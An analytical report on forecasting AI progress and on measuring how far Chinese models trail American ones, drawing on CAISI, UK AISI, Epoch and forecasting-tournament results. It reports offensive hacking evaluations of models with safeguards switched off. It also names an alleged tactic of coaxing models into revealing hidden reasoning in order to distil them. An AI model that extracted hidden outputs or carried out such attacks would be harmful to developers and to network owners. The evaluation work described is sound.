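The readers working alone were about as accurate as the market, so the data don't show a benefit from pooling many people's views. The reports' score, 0.252, is about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. But it may be a poor measure of the reports, because the readers' estimates of what a report implied closely followed their own opinions. Market traders also chose which questions to answer, which analysts writing reports can't do.

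Other evidence suggests that agencies lose accuracy by forecasting in words. Intelligence Community Directive 203 lets analysts choose among seven levels of likelihood, and "likely" covers 55% to 80%. Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues rounded forecasts from IARPA's tournament to similar categories and found that rounding reduced their accuracy, especially for the best forecasters. In proceedings published by the National Academies, Mellers argued that agencies can't judge whether a new tool or training course is useful without a numerical measure of accuracy.

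Mandel and Alan Barnes measured the accuracy of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit whose analysts attached numerical probabilities to their judgments. The forecasts were good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events that analysts called probable happened more often than the numbers implied. The underconfidence was worse on questions that mattered more to policy, perhaps because analysts fear being blamed for a prominent mistake. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of it afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

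Underconfidence can lead analysts to overstate dangers as well as understate them. An analyst who hedges despite good evidence that there is no danger leaves officials more worried than they should be.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasters have usually expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Their biggest miss was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

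The same people were too optimistic about clean energy technology, so they were not simply sceptical of new inventions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving trends, which suit that kind of program.

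By 2025 forecasters were doing better, at least on tests. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
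| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on two of the tests, to 72% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so some of the increase had already happened. The forecasters were also enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. On Cybench, some of them had guessed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. An analyst estimating a Chinese laboratory's abilities also has to guess whether it is withholding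 results.

The forecasters did worse on questions about risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks, and OpenAI did so in all three categories that could be scored. The median probabilities were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to prove much.

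The underestimates continued in 2026. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel surveyed in April and May expected the best figure to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

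The latest detailed score comes from a forecaster assessing their own predictions. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, had listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing in 2026 and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-August post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra judged that AI had managed or probably managed three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably managed one of the harder ones, original research good enough for a leading mathematics journal. Organising a wedding was still well beyond it. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, AI would be expected to manage four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of the year, so they may turn out to have been only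 slightly too low.

These forecasts concern the best models in the world, most of them American, so they don't show that estimates of Chinese AI need raising by a similar amount. If forecasters underestimate progress in both countries, their estimate of the gap could still be about right.

### Three questions about whether a rival is catching up

The question "Is China catching up?" is too vague for forecasts about it to be scored. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, explains how to break such a question down. A group first agrees on the topic and who needs the answer. It then writes scenarios, lists the forces driving each one and the signs that those forces are at work, and turns the signs into questions with definite answers. It keeps the questions whose answers would most change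 its view and arranges them on a map. The group revises the scenarios as the forecasts change and briefs officials in time for their planning. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a similar process, which a software company based on intelligence agencies' structured techniques.

For an estimate written in December 2026, the result might be these three questions, each about a different meaning of catching up:

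1. **Overall ability.** By 30 June 2027, will METR report an 80% time horizon for a Chinese model at least as long as the longest it had reported for an American model by 31 December 2026?
2. **A dangerous ability.** By 31 December 2027, will the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, publish an evaluation in which a Chinese model does at least as well on hacking tasks as every American model in the comparison?
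3. **Independence from American hardware.** By 31 December 2027, will a Chinese model reach the METR threshold in question 1, with its developer stating that it trained the model only on Chinese-made chips?

A "yes" on overall ability and a "no" on hardware would suggest that China was keeping up but still depended on foreign chips, which an official deciding on export controls would want to know.

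The group should agree in advance to cancel the question if METR tests no Chinese models before the deadline, because a "no" would then reflect METR's workload and not the models' capabilities. The 2025 survey had a similar problem when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, which left one question without an answer.

Three or more analysts would write down their probabilities separately, and someone would check that the numbers were consistent. For example, no analyst should give "yes" a higher probability on the hardware question than on a version of the METR question that also runs to the end of 2027, because a "yes" on the first requires a "yes" on the second. The group would then average the probabilities, update them monthly and score them when the deadlines passed.

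It could also ask the METR question in two forms, one supposing that Washington tightens chip controls in the spring and one supposing that it doesn't. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend such conditional questions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, because officials tend to ignore a forecast that doesn't show how their own decisions would change the outcome. The group could score only the version whose condition came true.

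### Where scoring stops working

Three questions are too few to tell whether an analyst is any good. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time will get three out of three right about half the time, and an overconfident one, whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time, will do so about one time in five. Agencies would need to score each analyst on dozens of questions, most of them about AI in general because there aren't enough about any one rival. That is feasible, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative and its two predecessors published 409 questions over seven seasons and scored 298 of them, with 3,433 people taking part.

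Some outcomes stay secret, which makes forecasts about them hard to score. A laboratory may never admit that it trained a model on a competitor's outputs, and a government may hide its best military system for years. An agency could score these forecasts on a classified system, but only if its collectors eventually found the answers. Rewarding analysts for their scores also gives them a reason to concentrate on published models, which could lead their office to underestimate any capabilities the rival is hiding.

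The hardest questions are about the distant future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought the coming century would be, so a good record doesn't show whose forecasts for 2050 to trust. Sarma and colleagues found no resolved forecasts of artificial general intelligence to check calibration against. They add that leading tests often stop separating the best models within two years, so if a question has a later deadline, its test may no longer distinguish them by then. Answers also depend heavily on definitions. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

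For these questions, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and to agree in advance on what would make them revise their plans. One trigger they suggest is an AI system that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, which an agency can observe whatever it believes about 2047.

### Joining forecasting to the structured techniques

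American agencies have had most of these tools for more than a decade without making much use of them. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz's (2022) case study of crowd forecasting in the agencies from 2010 to 2020 describes a long struggle to get the forecasts into analytic products. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed current and former national security officials and recommended that analysts state likelihoods as percentages. It also proposed a permanent forecasting platform in a central office, such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

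Perry World House preferred a platform that combines people's stated probabilities over one that runs a prediction market. This preference has some support from one comparison, in which adding traders' own stated probabilities to market prices made the forecasts more accurate than prices alone. If an agency does want a market, its design can affect accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to two kinds of market and found that one with an automatic trading partner, which always offers a price, was more accurate than one in which traders had to find each other.

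*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), published by RAND in May, argues that forecasting should support the techniques analysts already use, such as scenarios and red team analysis, rather than replace them. It also argues that well-designed questions and numerical probabilities fit the principles already set out in the agencies' directives. This approach is practical because analysts trained in the old methods can adopt the new ones without starting again, and managers don't have to treat past training as wasted.

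Some existing techniques may do harm. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, suggest that current standards of good practice could be lowering the quality of analysis, since hardly anyone has tested them. Attaching a probability to an ACH tally would only make a poor ranking look precise.

Some combinations look much more promising than others. A key assumptions check would be much more useful if the group gave each assumption a probability and a date for checking it. In an ACH matrix, analysts could enter the likelihoods that Heuer originally allowed and use software to apply Bayes' rule, starting from a base rate.

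An agency could test each pairing by having half its analysts use the technique alone and the other half use it with forecasting, then comparing the two groups' Brier scores on the same questions. It would have to run its own forecasting platform, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed and only its archive remains.

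## Measuring how far behind a rival's models are

To forecast when a rival will catch up, an analyst needs to know how far behind it is today. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that equals it on chosen tests. On 1 May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published an estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, lagged by about eight months. Other estimates for Chinese models that year ranged from six weeks to eleven months, largely because the methods differed.

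### What CAISI tested

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the weights of its V4 Pro model, so CAISI (2026) ran its own copy on cloud servers, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. It gave the model nine tests in five areas. Two were held-out, meaning their questions are private, so a developer can't have trained a model on them.

| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
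|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard security puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language; held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
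| Mathematics | Three contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 90–93% | 96–97% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in science and beat it in all three mathematics contests, but trailed badly in hacking and on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as V4 Pro, led or tied on every test.

### Turning many tests into one scale

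CAISI produced the combined scores with an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. The models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Because the program also estimates difficulty, it can compare models that were given different tests, provided the tests overlap. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 tests.

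Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives the odds, which in this model equal $e^{\theta - \delta}$. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = 10^{(S_A - S_B)/400}$$

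A gap of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.2, the square root of ten. The table below shows what various gaps mean for a weaker model, depending on how hard the task is for the leader.

| Points behind the leader | Where the leader succeeds 99% of the time | Where it succeeds 50% of the time | Where it succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (DeepSeek behind Opus 4.6) | 97% | 24% | 1.6% |
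| 400 | 91% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 460 (DeepSeek behind GPT-5.5) | 88% | 7% | 0.4% |

The gap barely shows on easy tasks or on tasks that almost no model can do, so ordinary test scores look closer than the combined ones. On a test with equal numbers of tasks from the three columns, the leader would average 51% and a model 460 points behind would average 32%, even though the leader's odds of success are 14 times higher on every task.

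All this assumes that a single ability determines performance on everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on this family of methods, lists the possibility of several abilities among its caveats. A single ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's results, because its model beat Opus 4.6 in three mathematics contests despite being 200 points below it.

A combined score averages a model's results across several abilities, so it depends on how they are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five areas and to each test within an area. ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test are each alone in their area, so each counts for a fifth of the score, while PortBench counts for a tenth and a single mathematics contest for a fifteenth. Half the weight therefore falls on the three tests where DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by most. CAISI had a reasonable case for these weights, because contests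 that every model nearly aces can't separate the models. But an agency that cared mainly about science would have weighted the tests differently and probably found a shorter lag.

### From points to months

CAISI fitted one straight line to the best American models' scores over time and another to the best Chinese models' scores. The American line ran about eight months ahead. A simpler comparison of release dates gives the same gap, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

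If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, would then change the estimated lag by only about two weeks. The choice of tests and conversion method affects the estimate far more.

Epoch AI's figures show how much the method of converting points into months matters. Its Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but adds an estimate of how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. It also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures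 probably differ because progress comes in jumps. An open model can match a closed one from four months ago even if the leading models have since improved more than they usually do in four months.

The amount of progress made in a month also changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before. A four-month lag now represents about as much progress as an eight-month lag did then, so the number of months between rivals can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

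### Private tests and a tester with a stake

DeepSeek's own results were more flattering, and suggested that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. But the company's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, put the model about three to six months behind the frontier. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that follows Chinese technology, suggested in *DeepSeek V4* that the gap felt larger.

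Private tests guard against inflated scores. Questions from public tests circulate online and end up in training data, and developers can also tune a model to do well on a well-known test without making it better at anything else.

CAISI's results are weak evidence that this happened with V4 Pro. The model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, and 44% on PortBench. But GPT-5.4 mini's score dropped by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder.

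Better evidence comes from *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that used 17 tests, eight of them private. For each test, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Overall, it found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. An analysis of Chinese open models alone gave nearly the same results for the past two years.

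Private tests can also exaggerate a lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret have other companies run the model instead of using the developer's servers, and those companies sometimes run it badly. Some of these tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have helped American scores. CAISI avoided the risk of another company running the model badly by running it itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published GPQA score. It concedes that a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. It had also not yet published a detailed description of PortBench, its own test, so outsiders could not judge whether the test was fair.

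The choice of comparisons also affects how the results look. One of CAISI's charts shows only tests on which DeepSeek trailed, so on its own it would mislead readers. The eight-month figure avoids this problem because CAISI committed to the full set of tests in advance. CAISI compared costs with a single American model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only one of similar ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The saving was much larger against a more expensive model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved. At advertised prices, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's cost $12.50.

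CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also licenses exports of AI chips. American officials would be suspicious if a Chinese ministry tested American models on questions it had written itself and found them eight months behind. It's hard to say which way any bias would run, because a long lag suggests that export controls are working, while a short one helps officials who want more money or tighter controls. CAISI has published findings that favour China, including the one on cost. The LessWrong analysis also found a similar lag on private tests, which gives CAISI's estimate some support, but both used ARC-AGI-2, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

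### The record before and after May

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, from September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. By May 2026 CAISI had reversed its finding on cost. In between, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the best Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on the Cybench hacking tests, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests, a pattern much like V4 Pro's.

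Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026 and alarmed Washington more. A week later CAISI and the British institute published a joint test of its hacking skills, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It had two parts:

- **Writing exploits.** On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. It never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.
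- **Attacking a network.** The testers gave each model access to a simulated company network and a chain of 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while two of the American models did so in six and seven.

K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, which is the right comparison for an analyst estimating national capability. A hospital worried about criminals needs to compare the models as the public gets them, because the American models come with their safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. However far behind K3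 was, it could already break into a small, badly defended network.

The British institute had separately estimated that open models trail by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. The LessWrong analysis found instead that the gap had grown since January 2025. Both could be right, since the institute's estimate covers only hacking, while the LessWrong analysis covers many skills and starts from a month when the gap was unusually small.

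### Why the estimates disagree

Assessments disagreed most about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). Only weeks earlier, after the DeepSeek test, The Decoder had published *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the gap was six months and added that "the months are denser now".

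The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied several methods to the same model.

| Question about Kimi K3 | Tests used | Answer in months |
|---|---|---|
| How old are the American models nearest to it in score? | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| How far apart are the two countries' trend lines? | Artificial Analysis index | 2.9 |
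| How old are the American models nearest to it in score? | Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| How far apart are the two countries' trend lines? | Epoch's index | 6.1 |
| How long after Anthropic's Mythos Preview will Moonshot match it? | Epoch's index | 8.6 |
| How long after Mythos Preview will any Chinese model match it, on the national trend? | Epoch's index | 11 |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tests. K3 is very good at short programming tasks and at work as an agent (carrying out a series of steps with little help), which together make up more than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index. It is much weaker at hard mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old American model. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests included no serious mathematics and no hacking.

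Estimates of a rival's lag also differ because analysts ask different questions. Looking backward, an analyst asks how long ago the leader's models were as good as the rival's are now, which existing data can answer. Looking forward, the analyst asks how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level, which requires a forecast. The two answers can be very different if the leader has just made a large jump, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

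Gaps given as percentages can also mislead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). If the scores are on an Elo-type scale and the leader has 1,500 points, that gap is about 40 points, and the leader wins about 56% of direct comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing the models. A percentage gap on such a scale therefore has no fixed meaning, and converting it into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

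News reports often treat percentages from different sources as one series. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence figure based on the LiveBench ranking, down from 9% a month before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record", but Stanford's figure from the spring was even lower.

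American estimates from the autumn were less dramatic. At a Harvard forum in October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition, agreed there that America was ahead at the frontier but called the race increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

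### Checking the assumptions behind "eight months behind"

CAISI's finding was about one model's performance on a set of tests. An official who hears it is likely to repeat it as "China is eight months behind", a claim that requires several more assumptions. The table applies a key assumptions check to that claim, and its sorting of the assumptions is illustrative.

| Premise | Support | The real lag is longer if | The real lag is shorter if |
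|---|---|---|---|
| The best released model is the best one held | Unsupported | American companies hold models back for longer | Chinese companies or the state do |
| The tests sample what matters to a state | Uncertain | It mainly needs long, independent work | It mainly needs cheap models that are good enough |
| The testers got the best out of every model | Uncertain | They underrated the American models | They underrated the Chinese one |
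| A past lag predicts the time to catch up | Unsupported | The leaders are speeding up | Followers are finding quicker ways to copy |
| One company stands for the country | Uncertain | The state can't use that company's best work | Another Chinese company has a better model |

CAISI compared publicly released models, but companies finish models before releasing them and sometimes hold them back for months. The lag in development equals the lag in release, plus the time the American company held its model, minus the time the Chinese company held its own. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 for three months and DeepSeek had held V4 Pro for one, the eight-month lag in release would mean a ten-month lag in development.

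Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and scaling01 thinks longer safety testing adds about a month to American release times. Unreleased Chinese models are harder to assess. Chinese laboratories have published most of their best work, but ChinaTalk noted in April that some were moving away from open release, and a military programme would not publish anything. On the public evidence, the eight-month estimate is more likely to be too short than too long. An analyst whose job is to prevent surprise should still worry more about a hidden Chinese model, because missing one would make America complacent.

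A state might want AI to break into foreign networks, run factories, sort intelligence or design weapons, but CAISI's tests cover only some of the skills involved. The gap also seems to be wider on longer tasks. V4 Pro matched a five-month-old American model on the British institute's short hacking tasks but did worse than a seven-month-old one on the long simulated attack. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the gap is larger still on real work, because the big American companies have more customers to learn from. But a ministry that wants to put an assistant in every government office may care far more about price than about how many months V4 Pro lags, and the model may already be good enough for that purpose.

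**Drawing out the models' abilities.** CAISI gave every model the same budget and the same simple program for working through long tasks. This may put some models at a disadvantage, because a model may do much better with a program designed for it. The British institute says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, since it did not try to tune them. The same problem can affect American models. A reader of the LessWrong analysis pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were about six points below the official ones, although some of that gap may arise because CAISI averages the test differently. The errors partly cancel, and this premise is probably the safest of the five. An agency could test it cheaply by having a second team spend a month trying to improve the Chinese model's results.

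**Catching up.** Officials get this premise wrong most often, because "eight months behind" sounds like a forecast. Read that way in May 2026, it meant that a Chinese model would match GPT-5.5 around the end of the year. Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, within three months, so the forecast was far too slow by that measure. On Epoch's index, the forecast could still come true, because K3's preliminary score was still below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, an older model.

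Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, but the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. The British institute warns that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the leaders' recent jumps in hacking ability. K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, after new American models came out, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Whether the lag grows or shrinks depends on its causes, such as access to chips and distillation, and measuring the lag does not identify them.

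One company's lag can differ from its country's. DeepSeek led China in April, but Z.ai had arguably taken the lead by June and Moonshot by July, when Alibaba also previewed a strong rival. CAISI had already noted in December 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching the frontier. A lag measured on one company is therefore too long whenever a competitor has a better model. It may also be too long because the companies divide China's chips and researchers among them, and a government that pooled these might move faster. It may be too short if the best company doesn't work closely with the state, or if the ministries and armed forces are slow to adopt what it makes.

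An analyst who applies the check would separate the measurement from the forecast. The measurement could read, "In April 2026, on tests that CAISI chose in advance, the best Chinese model it had tested performed about as well as the best American model of August 2025." The forecast would be a question with a deadline and a probability, like those in the previous section.

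## Explaining a rival's sudden advance

When a rival's lag shrinks, the cause affects how Washington can respond. If the rival trained its model on smuggled chips, the government can enforce export controls more strictly. If the rival trained it on answers copied from American models, the American companies can police their accounts. If its engineers found a better way to train, neither step will help much. The cause also affects the forecast, since a company that depends on copying the leader will struggle to overtake the leader.

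### Two surprises

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, the leading American model of that kind. Anyone could download it. Its low cost caused even more alarm than its performance, because DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model it built R1 from, cost about $5.6 million. A week after the release, investors sold so much Nvidia stock that the chipmaker's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day.

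Many people misread DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure. The company had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, and left out earlier research and experiments.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The test results described in the previous section caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), about four times as many as R1. Investors could see R1 as a discount substitute for American models, but Moonshot did not price K3 as one, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

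People have offered three main explanations for these advances: better training methods, distillation of American models, and chips that the companies did not declare or were not allowed to buy.

### Evidence of better methods

Technical commentators credited R1's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning, and engineering that used scarce chips efficiently. The architecture saves computation because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method can teach a model to reason without showing it a stronger model's reasoning. DeepSeek published the method, and within weeks other researchers had reproduced its main effect on small models, which is good evidence that the method works.

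K3 also shows real design work. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes its structure from the files Moonshot released. K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, under 4% of the total. In 69 of its 93 layers, it keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier word, so long documents take less computation to process. The other 24 can look back at everything. An earlier, much smaller Moonshot model had almost the same ratio of the two kinds of layer, so the company seems to have developed the design over time.

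Published weights show a model's architecture but not its training data. A company could design an excellent architecture and then train the model on Claude's answers, so Moonshot's design is strong evidence that its engineers are good but only weak evidence against distillation.

### Evidence of distillation

Some Chinese researchers openly describe training models on the output of US ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built a set of 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to write training material in several languages.

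These papers prove that Chinese developers distil American models, but not that R1 or K3 depended on it. The claim that they did rests mainly on accusations by American officials and companies. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July, six days after K3's announcement, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

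*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since by his dates Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. It also quotes researchers who objected that there was no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright objection matters legally but does not help explain why K3 is good.

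Xian's reply is a strong argument that K3 is not simply a copy of Fable, because the main training of such a large model takes months. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers in the shorter final stage, when developers train a model on selected examples. Two weeks might be enough for that, and Moonshot may have had longer. Bartak (2026), in *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5*, a post on a software company's blog, describes watching Fable "vanish for 19 days", which would fit a release in June followed by a withdrawal. That is thin evidence, but an analyst should check the dates before relying on Xian's joke. OpenAI was more cautious than the White House. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin,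 2026).

### The September advisory

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the fullest official accusation on 8 September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as transfer stations, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and coaxed models into writing out reasoning that their developers keep hidden. The agencies stated that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, and concluded that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' development, not a supplement to it.

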